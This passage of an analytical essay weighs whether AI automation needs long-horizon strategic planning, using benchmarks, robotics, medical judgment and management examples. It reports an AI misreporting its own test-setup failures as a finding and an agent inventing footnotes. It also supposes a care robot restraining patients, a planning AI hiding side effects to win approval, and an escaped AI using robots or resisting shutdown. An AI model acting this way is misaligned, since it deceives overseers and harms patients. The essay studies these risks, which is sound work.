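AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional would need for a project increased. AI systems could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. If AI mainly lacked long-range planning, one would expect it to do worse on longer projects. But even the longest of these projects come with a client's brief and a definite end, so the result is weak evidence about work where somebody must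 decide what to do over several years.

AI does far better on OpenAI's GDPval, another test of realistic job tasks. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals on 83% of the tasks, which cover 44 occupations in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that models reached the human level on GDPval soon after its release without much visible effect on the economy. It argues that this is because benchmarks favor clean tasks with a clear end, which are easy to score. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, extend this criticism to the Remote Labor Index. They expect AI to become more useful as scores improve, but argue that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could automate a whole profession.

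Epoch AI has therefore tried to automate its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees. None of the work would have passed without revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving taste or judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that the newer models also fell short of the employee standard. However, Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

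### Long tasks and messy tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report METR's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which were about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. A year earlier, the leading Claude model could complete tasks of about 12 minutes at the 80% rate. Since 2024, the task lengths have doubled roughly every 89 days.

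The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. Newer models have appeared since. If the trend continued, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time would reach a 40-hour week by mid-2027.

These measurements come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can often check the answer. The numbers are much lower for messier work. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that task lengths are 40 to 100 times shorter when a system has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a horizon of five hours could shrink to three minutes. In February 2026, AI agents could not reliably move an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack, and one agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

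AI performance on messy tasks, however, has been improving at about the same pace as on tidy ones, with roughly two doublings a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. At two doublings a year, a factor of 40 to 100 takes about three years, or five to seven doublings, so messiness may delay automation by a few years without stopping it.

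AI is quickly catching up with human experts at work done entirely on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick adds that this definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people, which make up much of most jobs.

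### Moravec's paradox

Algebra and chess are hard for people but have often been easy for computers, while tasks a small child does without effort, such as walking through a cluttered room or picking up a toy, have been hard for computers. This pattern is called *Moravec's paradox* after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in 1988. A common explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them well without noticing how complex they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people notice it because they find it difficult.

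The paradox implies that how impressive a task looks is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. We shouldn't expect machines to master strategy last just because it seems like a higher skill than wiring a socket.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts the idea into a growth model. In Restrepo's model, each kind of work has a parameter α, the amount of computation needed to replace one unit of human work. Bara divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and gives physical tasks a much higher α. Bara also allows α to be infinite for some essential physical tasks, which means no amount of computation can do them.

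Bara presents this as dropping an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but costs in Restrepo's model already differ from task to task. The new results come from giving up one of Restrepo's two premises, either that every task has a finite cost or that computing power grows without limit. If computing power levels off at some maximum Q, people keep doing an essential physical task when

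α · L > Q

where L is the amount of human work that goes into the task. If computing power grows forever, people keep the task only if its α is infinite.

Bara then combines cognitive output X_c and physical output X_p into total output:

Y = X_c^(1−β) · X_p^β

In Bara's model, when people do all the physical work and computers do all the cognitive work, workers receive a fixed share β of income. In Restrepo's model, their share falls to zero. Bara's result depends on setting the elasticity of substitution σ at exactly one. If β is one half and computing power grows by 22% a year, output keeps growing by about 10% a year even if physical work never increases. With σ below one, growth would slow down, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model when people always keep some tasks.

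Bara illustrates the delay with an example in which replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. The economy uses a billion hours of labor a year, and its computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22% annually. Computing power is enough to replace all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

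The 92 years should not be taken seriously as a forecast. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing power at about 10²² operations per *second*, while the example uses the same number per *year*. A year has about 32 million seconds, so this difference alone brings the date forward by 86 years. The example also sets the whole world's computing power against the labor of only half a million full-time workers. Recalculating it with one change at a time gives very different dates:

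| Change to Bara's example | Years until physical work can be automated |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| World computing power converted from seconds to years | 6 |
| Computing power doubles every year | 27 |
| Lower end of Bara's range for what robots need | 64 |
| Three billion workers instead of half a million | 136 |

With the units corrected, the example also has far more computing power than it needs to replace all cognitive work from the start. AI had not replaced all cognitive work in 2025, so either the example greatly underestimates the computing power required, or computing power was not the main obstacle. It may not be the main obstacle for physical work either, because a robot also needs hands, sensors, motors and batteries, and somebody has to work out how to control them. The part of Bara's paper that still holds is its conditional result that people keep an essential physical task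 indefinitely only if machines can never do it or if the resources to run them stop growing.

### What robots could do in 2026

Robots are already common in places engineers have designed around them. Amazon runs more than a million mobile robots, mostly to move goods around warehouses. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga collected results for more capable machines up to March 2026. At a BMW plant, a humanoid robot from Figure AI loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 operating hours and placed more than 99% of them accurately. Its rate of 72 parts an hour is steady but not fast. Agility Robotics' Digit, which works in Amazon warehouses, completes 98% of its tasks and costs an estimated $10 to $12 an hour, compared with about $30 for a human worker.

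Robots are much less dependable in places that nobody has prepared for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that robots struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving vehicles a notable exception. Waymo's driverless taxis provided more than 450,000 paid rides a week by early 2026. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga count these taxis as the one big commercial success in unpredictable settings. But driving requires avoiding objects rather than handling them, so driverless taxis are weak evidence about whether a robot could feed cable through an old wall.

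Drawing blood is a better test of dexterity, because every arm is different. A machine from the company Vitestro found the vein on the first attempt in 95% of about 4,000 patients. Harvest CROO, which makes strawberry-picking robots, announced in 2025 that its machines could compete commercially with human pickers. But each of these machines does only one job. The most promising route to a robot that can do many jobs is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. According to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, the success rates of these models still drop by 20% to 50% in situations that differ from their training.

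Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 98% of the time. If it can't notice and fix its mistakes, it will finish the job correctly only 36% of the time. A warehouse worker can pick up a box that a robot drops, but faulty wiring behind a finished wall can start a fire, and a patient who falls because a robot loses its grip may break a hip.

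Cost is less of an obstacle where robots already work. Digit is cheaper than a person if the estimate is right, and Goldman Sachs reports that the cost of making humanoid robots has been falling by 40% a year. But an hourly cost from a warehouse doesn't directly apply to a house, where the robot would have to travel to the job, work around furniture and perhaps bring a person to supervise.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect automation of some valuable tasks in unpredictable settings to reach commercial scale between 2029 and 2033, and broad use between 2033 and 2038. They see no clear date for automating work that combines perception, movement and handling under time pressure. That work, which probably includes much of professional sport, takes up only 0.6% of labor time.

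### How far ahead does an electrician plan?

An electrician rewiring a renovated building first inspects the old wiring and finds out what the owner wants. The electrician then calculates the load, decides where the circuits will run, orders materials and agrees with the plasterer when the walls will be open. After that, the electrician does the physical work of cutting the power, pulling cable, connecting it and testing every circuit. The job may take days or weeks. The plan can change when a wall turns out to contain a steel beam, but the job has a clear result, which is working circuits that pass inspection.

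The wiring should also stay safe for decades, but the electrician doesn't have to predict that far ahead. Engineers have studied past fires and written what they learned into electrical codes, which specify, for example, how thick a cable must be for a given current. By following the code, the electrician gets most of the benefit of long-range foresight from checks that take minutes. A robot could do the same. Its task horizon would be a few weeks, and its goal horizon would not have to extend past the inspection.

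Different workers can also do the planning and the manual work. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* describes how one of its authors repaired household plumbing by sending photographs to Claude and following its instructions. A robot could do the manual work while a separate system made the diagnosis, and neither would need a goal that extended beyond the repair.

A carer's planning usually covers an even shorter period. When a man with dementia gets up at three in the morning, convinced that he is late for work, the carer has to guess whether he is in pain, hungry or frightened, keep him from falling, and persuade him to sit down or go back to bed. The carer is trying to keep him safe and reasonably calm until morning. Decisions about his medication or a move to a nursing home require planning much further ahead, but doctors and relatives usually make them.

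A carer must understand another person's mind well enough to predict, and sometimes influence, how the patient will react. That makes care harder to specify than wiring, and it creates ways for a badly trained robot to do harm. If its designers rewarded it for quiet nights, it might learn to keep patients in bed against their will. This would be misalignment and a serious failure of care, but the harm would be local, as in Carlsmith's example of an electricity grid that leaves one town without power. It would not grow into a threat to society unless the robot also sought influence beyond the patient's room.

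Neither job therefore seems to require strategic awareness. This conclusion is based on how people do the work, and Carlsmith's warning about such comparisons applies in both directions. Developers could still put a strategically aware system into a robot, for instance if one general model were the cheapest way to control many kinds of machine.

### Could general-purpose robots arrive by 2030?

The blogger Bayesian Investor disputes the longer estimates for robots and expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's five tasks growth requires. In the blogger's view, robot software can already learn about as well as people do, and improving it mostly takes more data and computing power, not new scientific insight. The main obstacle left, on this view, is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. The blogger cites two robotics projects, ALOHA Unleashed and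 π0, as evidence that better software can make up for clumsy hardware, and also thinks the rapidly lengthening task horizons measured by METR will carry over from cognitive to physical work.

Recent progress gives this view some support. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models "made substantial progress on robotics evaluations" in prerelease testing. If general models keep getting better at controlling robots, the slow pace of robotics in the past may be a poor guide to its future. Retraining a robot for each new job would also become cheaper, and cheap retraining is much of what makes a robot general-purpose.

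The drop in success outside familiar situations is the strongest evidence on the other side, because it is largely a failure of software to generalize. More data might solve this, but nobody has shown how much would be enough. METR's results are also weak evidence about physical work. The task lengths METR reports are 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI system has to use a screen, which is far more orderly than a building site.

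Even if robots as capable as a typical worker appeared in 2030, building enough of them would take time. Companies installed about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. If annual installations doubled every year, about one million would be installed from 2025 through 2030. In the United States alone, handling objects in unpredictable settings takes up roughly a fifth of labor time, the equivalent of about 32 million full-time workers. The comparison is rough because robots can work nights and many useful ones won't be humanoid. But a large physical bottleneck could remain for years after the first capable machine appeared, unless production grew much faster than doubling each year or robots began building other robots.

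### Robots and dependence on people

A robot does not have to be strategic to wire a house or lift a patient, which is encouraging for anyone who wants faster growth without strategic AI. But a large workforce of such robots could make other AI systems less dependent on people. Today, any AI system that escaped human control would rely on people to run power stations, repair cooling systems, make chips and mine the copper for new cables. People could refuse to do that work, or stop once they understood what it was for. A strategic system could try to pay, deceive or threaten them, but it would still need their cooperation.

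Robots would weaken this dependence even if none of them had long-term goals. They would add to what Bengio and colleagues call a system's affordances. A system confined to computers could control millions of robots by taking over the software that directs them, even if the robots could not identify who was giving the orders.

The weak-link argument also applies to an AI system trying to survive without people. It would need every essential kind of physical work, and the scarcest kind would limit it. A million warehouse robots would not help much if only people could repair high-voltage transformers. The need for human electricians, which limits growth, would also limit such a system for a while, and automating their work would remove both limits.

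## What is missing when a task is said to need human judgment?

Even if robots could do every kind of physical work, people would still have the tasks that supposedly need human judgment. "Judgment" covers several abilities, and a machine might have some and lack others. Suppose an AI system reads the records of a 74-year-old pianist with weak kidneys who has just had surgery for colon cancer. It proposes six months of chemotherapy. The drugs would make the cancer less likely to return, but they could leave her fingers permanently numb. Treatment can't start until a doctor approves the plan.

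Approving the plan involves at least four things. Somebody has to decide what is worth wanting, here by weighing a lower risk of cancer against the patient's ability to play. Somebody has to decide well with little data, because few patients in clinical trials resemble her. The doctor also has to check the plan, though its results will take years to appear, and be answerable if it goes wrong.

### What is worth wanting

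Economists often separate judgment from prediction. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats recent AI as an improvement in prediction. It defines judgment as determining payoffs, meaning how good or bad each possible result of an action would be.

Suppose the system correctly predicts that chemotherapy would cut the chance of the cancer returning from 30% to 22%, with a 15% chance of lasting numbness. Count a return of the cancer as a loss of 1 and numb fingers as a loss of v. Chemotherapy is then the better choice when

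0.08 × 1 > 0.15 × v

which means when v is below about 0.53. Someone who thinks numb fingers would be a third as bad as cancer should accept the treatment, and a pianist who thinks they would be two-thirds as bad should refuse it. Better predictions would change the percentages, but they would not supply v.

A machine could help find v by describing life with numb fingers and asking the patient what she would give up to avoid it. That conversation might take an hour. Her wishes may concern the next ten years, but the system can record them without long-term aims of its own or strategic awareness.

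The question is harder when people disagree about, say, whether a hospital should buy a scanner or hire more nurses. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to keep a role in "resolving value conflicts that objective functions cannot capture". Skill at planning doesn't settle such conflicts, because people first have to agree on whose wishes count and how much.

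### Deciding with little data

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu distinguishes tasks that are easy for AI to learn from tasks that are hard. He counts a task as hard when many features of the particular situation affect the decision and there is no objective measure of success that AI can learn from. He estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he accounts for the hard tasks.

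The estimate multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving. For example, a 10% saving in tasks that make up 5% of the economy would raise output by about 0.5%. This method works for small changes but is of little use for estimating the effect of automating the last bottlenecks, where Jones and Tonetti's formula gives steeply rising gains. The estimate also relies on early evidence about what AI could do.

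Acemoglu's definition remains useful because it combines two obstacles, missing context and the lack of a measure of success. A system can often get missing context by reading more of the patient's records or asking her questions. The lack of a measure is harder to overcome, since a system that learns by practice needs some way to score its attempts. If the pianist's cancer never returns, nobody will know whether the drugs prevented it or she would have stayed well without them.

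The doctor has the same problem, and may have treated only a handful of patients like her. Both the doctor and the machine must rely on general knowledge of kidneys, tumors and drugs. Catalini and colleagues suggest that much human intuition may be the brain processing data that nobody has yet learned to compress. That is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that people will always decide better when data are scarce.

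Scarce data could still delay automation for a long time. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data both improve the tasks machines already do and let machines take on new ones. Even when the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law, which is slow in the long run. For example, if people did 40% of tasks after 10 years and that share halved each time the elapsed time doubled, they would do 20% after 20 years and still 5% after 80. Growth can still become explosive in this model, as in Jones and Tonetti's intermediate case.

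A system that chooses chemotherapy for its effect on survival in five years has a long goal horizon. It needs a model of the patient's body and the drugs, but as with the forestry program that plans for timber in 60 years, the model does not have to include what the system could do with more power.

### Checking work when the result takes years

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will become the scarce input as AI makes other work cheap. Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power and more recorded knowledge push the first cost down. The second is

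cost of checking = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the expert's stock of experience. An expert does not spend all of t working, but remains liable throughout for any error that nobody has found. People check the work only if this cost is below B, the most they are willing to pay for checking.

A long delay can put a check far above B. Suppose w is 1, S is 10 and B is 5, with time measured in days. Checking an insulin dose with a blood test the next day comes to 0.1, well below B. Checking chemotherapy by its result after five years comes to 182.5, and the doctor would need about 36 times as much experience to bring that down to B.

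The two costs divide work into four zones, shown here with medical examples:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | *Safe industrial zone*: adjusting an insulin dose | *Runaway risk zone*: choosing chemotherapy for its effect over five years |
| **Expensive to automate** | *Human artisan zone*: setting a broken arm, which an X-ray can check | *Pure tacit zone*: helping a patient come to terms with dying |

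The runaway risk zone grows as automation gets cheaper, and companies have a reason to deploy AI there because they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues therefore reject Restrepo's conclusion that an automated economy would lose little without human workers, and argue that it would still need people to check the AI's work.

The argument is more convincing in words than in the equations. Catalini and colleagues write that economic value is "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth", but their production function has no such cap. It combines human work that nobody can yet measure, H, with measurable work, M, which includes whatever AI work people can verify:

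effective labor = H^(1−α) × M^α

If α is one half and M grows 100-fold, effective labor grows tenfold with no extra human work. Checking is still a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, because one more unit of H becomes ever more valuable, but it slows growth without stopping it. The model's economy instead gets into trouble because unverified AI work adds nothing to output and its misaligned part drains resources. That is a harsh assumption, since a chemotherapy plan can be right even if nobody has checked it.

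The formula also omits a better argument that Catalini and colleagues make elsewhere in the paper. A doctor who can judge one plan well may not have time to check a hundred that arrive at once.

Hospitals could make checking easier. A test that showed within weeks whether treatment was working would shorten t, and results from earlier patients already let doctors assess a plan without waiting five years. A second AI system could also check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that both may miss the same mistakes. Suppose the first system makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of plans and the second misses 10% of mistakes. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of all plans are dangerous but still approved, whereas if the second system misses every mistake the first one makes, the figure is 5%. The concern seems realistic, because the automated judge passed almost three times as many freelance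 projects as human evaluators did.

The supply of human checkers may shrink too. In the simplest version of the model, an expert's experience settles at

S* = (routine practice + simulated practice) / rate at which experience fades

If young doctors learn only through routine work, and AI takes over 80% of that work with nothing to replace it, S* falls by 80%. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the prediction but doesn't show that expertise has already declined. They point out that every correction an expert makes can become training data, so experts who check AI's work help to automate their own jobs.

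Checking a plan does not in itself require long-term goals, since the task ends with a verdict. Strategic awareness is rarely necessary either. A checker that looks for deliberate deception has to understand what another system might gain by deceiving people, but it can use that knowledge without planning to gain anything itself.

### Keeping the last task in a job

Once AI has taken over diagnosis and drafting, a doctor's only remaining task may be approval. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) models what could happen to such a worker. In the model, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines have not taken over.

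Suppose a doctor has nine hours for diagnosis, drafting a plan and approving it. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the result is the product of the three qualities. Three hours on each gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If machines do the first two tasks at quality 3, the doctor can spend all nine hours on approval, and the result rises to 3 × 3 × 9 = 81. With machines of quality 1, it would fall to 1 × 1 × 9 = 9. Partial automation can therefore raise the doctor's pay, as Gans and Goldfarb conclude, but only until a machine can approve plans too.

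### Who answers for the result?

If the treatment harms the pianist, she can demand an explanation, sue the doctor or ask a medical board to revoke the doctor's license. These threats encourage care because the doctor wants to keep practicing for years. An AI system with nothing to lose cannot be held accountable in this way, however accurate it is.

Developers could try to make an AI system answerable in the way a person is by giving it something to lose, such as money or its own continued operation. For this to work, the system would have to care about keeping what it has and understand how its actions put that at risk. It would therefore need longer-term goals and some strategic awareness, and it would have a reason to resist being shut down. This kind of accountability could create the danger that accountability is supposed to reduce.

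This is unnecessary because people can hold the hospital, the developer or an insurer responsible instead. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell results insured against failure. An insurer would still have to estimate a risk that may take years to become apparent, and a payment might not satisfy a patient who wants somebody to explain what happened. But solving these problems does not require an AI system to have lasting goals.

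### Decisions that people choose to keep

People may reserve some decisions for themselves even when machines would decide better. They already reserve the sentencing of defendants, and a hospital could keep requiring a doctor's signature even after AI had become better than doctors at making decisions about chemotherapy.

In November 2026, AI leaders disagreed about how much authority people should hand to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. It cited an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the machines are demonstrably safer,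 people will die if we refuse to use them. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for people to keep control of the future.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its original report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's earlier writing that he supports a handover. Anthropic says that it trains its Claude models not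 to undermine human oversight.

Approving chemotherapy falls between Amodei's two categories. Writing the plan is a task, but deciding that a patient will receive the drugs is also a small exercise of authority over her. A health service that automated millions of these approvals would transfer a good deal of power to AI without deciding that AI should govern medicine.

In the remarks that Mills and Castro report, the two sides disagree mainly about who should have authority, and neither side's case depends on AI having poor judgment. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of governments and companies, whether or not they like the idea. Ball calls this a "silent consensus" and says people share "the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent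 Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Governments also say they want people to keep making some decisions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve people (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the talks was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). But neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who has one minute to approve a hundred targets is involved in the decisions but can hardly judge them.

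Competition could also make such a choice hard to sustain. According to Mills, Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Hospitals face a milder version of this pressure, because each hour spent waiting for a signature matters more as the rest of treatment gets faster. Unlike a shortage of electricians, a bottleneck that exists only because of a rule can disappear as soon as somebody changes the rule.

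### Is good judgment already planning?

One could object that separating judgment from planning is artificial. Good judgment about a treatment means predicting what each option would do and choosing the one that best serves the patient, which is almost exactly how Carlsmith defines agentic planning. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI agents to "increasingly internalize" the judgment that economists have reserved for people, by simulating the results of different choices.

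The objection is right about planning, at least for a system that makes the choice itself. Whether the system also needs strategic awareness depends on what it has to predict. A doctor choosing a drug has to predict how a patient's body will respond, while the chief executive of a hospital network has to predict what staff, competitors and regulators will do, including how they would respond to a change in who holds power. The case for separating good judgment from strategic awareness is therefore much stronger for the doctor's work than for the executive's.

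Even an AI system that only plans medical treatment can learn to influence doctors in ways nobody intended. Suppose developers reward it for five-year survival, and it learns that doctors approve more chemotherapy when its reports say less about numbness, a side effect. It might then play down the numbness to get its plans approved. To do this, it would need to understand only one doctor's habits, far less than it would need to understand to take over a hospital. A system that only estimated the risks and left the choice to the patient and doctor would have less reason to mislead them, provided its training rewarded accuracy and not approval.

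### What changes when nobody has to approve

An AI system with little strategic ability could take over the doctor's approval, so this kind of automation may not have to wait for more dangerous systems. But it would remove a person who can refuse. Different doctors tend to make different mistakes, but if a thousand hospitals rely on the same approving system, one flaw can harm patients in all of them before the long-term results reveal it.

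Automated approval could also make medicine easier to misuse. Today, a criminal or another system would have to deceive many doctors. If software approved every treatment plan, taking control of that software might be enough. This risk would exist even if the software did not seek power and had no goals beyond the next patient.

Requiring a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee that the doctor checks the plan. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand the systems that run finance, politics and science. A doctor who signs a hundred plans a day without being able to follow them has already given up most of the decision. To keep the decision with doctors, the hospital would have to give them enough time to question the plans and enough practice to know when one is wrong, and accept that some treatment would start later.

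## Does running an organization require strategy over years?

The chief executive of a hospital network has to think about power, which a doctor approving chemotherapy can ignore. Restrepo lists decision making among the likely bottlenecks. If an executive's work needs a planner with distant goals and a good understanding of power, faster growth may require the kind of system Carlsmith worries about.

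Managers also do a great deal that isn't strategy. They divide money and staff among departments, negotiate with suppliers, keep many people's work consistent, and revise plans when something goes wrong. In a network of eight hospitals, the wait before anyone can judge a decision might vary like this:

| Decision | Wait for a clear result | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Filling next week's night shifts | Days | Memory and reliability |
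| Moving nurses between hospitals during a flu outbreak | Weeks | Current records and authority to move people |
| Agreeing on a price for surgical gloves | Months | Understanding the supplier, and authority to sign |
| Revising a building project when costs rise | Months | Knowing what depends on what, and authority over the budget |
| Opening a cancer center in a growing suburb | Ten years or more | Predicting patients, rivals and regulators far ahead |

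*Coordination* means keeping many people's actions consistent. *Strategy* means choosing between options whose merits become clear only years later. The cancer center is a strategic choice, while the other four decisions are mostly coordination and bargaining.

Much of coordination consists of short exchanges and shared records. Forty departments would need 780 lines of communication to keep each other informed directly, but only 40 if they all updated one shared record. An AI system could maintain that record, notice when two surgeons have booked the same operating room, and reschedule one of them. It would need a good memory and permission to change bookings, but it would not need goals that extend beyond the week.

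Dealing with outsiders is harder to reduce to short exchanges. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, argue that AI agents competing for work will have to reason about rivals and about their own reputations, because clients cannot see directly how able an agent is or how hard it tries. In their model, an agent maximizes

Σ δᵗ × (payments at time t − costs at time t)

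over an unlimited future, where δ is below one and sets how much weight each later period receives. Suppose an agent can overcharge a client by $100 today, but the damage to its reputation then costs it $15 in every later period. That future loss is worth 15 × δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5 it comes to $15, so cheating pays. At δ = 0.9 it comes to $135, so honesty pays.

Reputation therefore restrains only an agent that cares about the future. But the company that runs the agent can forbid overcharging and regularly check the invoices, which protects the company's reputation for years even if the agent wants only to finish the current job. As with the electrical code, the agent can follow the rule without foresight, and checking its compliance takes minutes.

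### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

Rules and records do not settle whether to build the cancer center. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that AI would have much less of an advantage in such decisions than in engineering. They call an engineer's goal short-term even on a slow project, because other people can evaluate the design on its own merits, for example by testing whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. But nobody can confidently assess a chief executive's strategy until the company has carried it out.

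Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and give reasons that people can check, for example that selling a product at a loss would gain market share. An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it found strategies too intricate to explain, as a chess program may sacrifice its queen based on thousands of possible continuations. To benefit, the board would have to keep following such a strategy without understanding it. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would agree to this and see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

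They argue that AI could take control from people only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. Somebody will build a powerful AI system with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful.

The essay accepts for the sake of argument that long-term AI is possible and focuses on the second hypothesis. A hostile system with long-term goals would have to outdo people using short-term AI to find security flaws, design weapons and analyze the system's behavior. If short-term AI is nearly as useful as long-term AI, those people may be able to match it. A company could also do without long-term AI and lose little to its competitors, so growth would not depend on building it.

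Their main reason for doubting the second hypothesis is that intelligence brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. Complex weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks at longer ranges until they do no better than the seasonal average. Suppose small errors in a business forecast double every month. A forecast that starts with an error of 1% is completely wrong after about 6.6 months. With ten times better information, the error starts at 0.1% and the forecast lasts about ten months, so the tenfold improvement adds only a little over three months.

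Barak and Edelman support the argument with data on Swedish men, who took a cognitive test when they entered the army. The data, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, show how far each occupation's average score lies above the population's average, in standard deviations:

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
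| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on tests of cognitive ability. Barak and Edelman argue that if rapid information processing were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

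### How good is the evidence against AI strategists?

Critics answered that businesses differ from the weather because money, knowledge and technology can accumulate for a very long time, while weather fluctuates around a stable climate. A company that cannot predict what customers will want in ten years can still predict that cash, skilled staff and good machines will be useful. One could reply that people can follow this simple rule as well as any machine, which is a fair defense of human chief executives but does little to make a misaligned planner safer. When the future is hard to predict, resources that are useful in many possible futures become more attractive, so a system can have a reason to seek power even if it cannot foresee much.

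The Swedish scores are weak evidence. A test of this kind doesn't distinguish well between people near the top of the range, and it doesn't measure charm, persistence or knowledge of an industry. Chief executives' scores in the table also rise with the size of their companies, and other research on the same data found that cognitive ability rises modestly with a company's assets and its chief executive's pay. All the data come from humans, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range would achieve.

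Some studies have also found that certain chief executives get consistently better results than others. Barak and Edelman point out that Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple and failed at NeXT, but one career cannot outweigh a pattern across many firms. Boards might adopt an AI chief executive even if it fell far short of the complete dominance that the second hypothesis describes. If it made a company grow two percentage points faster each year, that company would be nearly 50% larger after 20 years than an otherwise identical rival.

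A reader commenting on the essay questions the division, saying that good software engineers often plan years ahead, while many companies concentrate on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. If that is right, people already run large organizations with shorter-term goals than the word "strategy" implies, though perhaps not as well as they could.

### What has changed in training since 2022

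Some of Barak and Edelman's claims about training are out of date. In 2022, reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games, and they saw a basic obstacle to using it more widely. If a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward is

(1 − p)^H

At p = 1%, the system reaches the reward in 37% of 100-step attempts but in only about one in 23,000 1,000-step attempts. Nearly all the long attempts therefore provide no useful signal to learn from.

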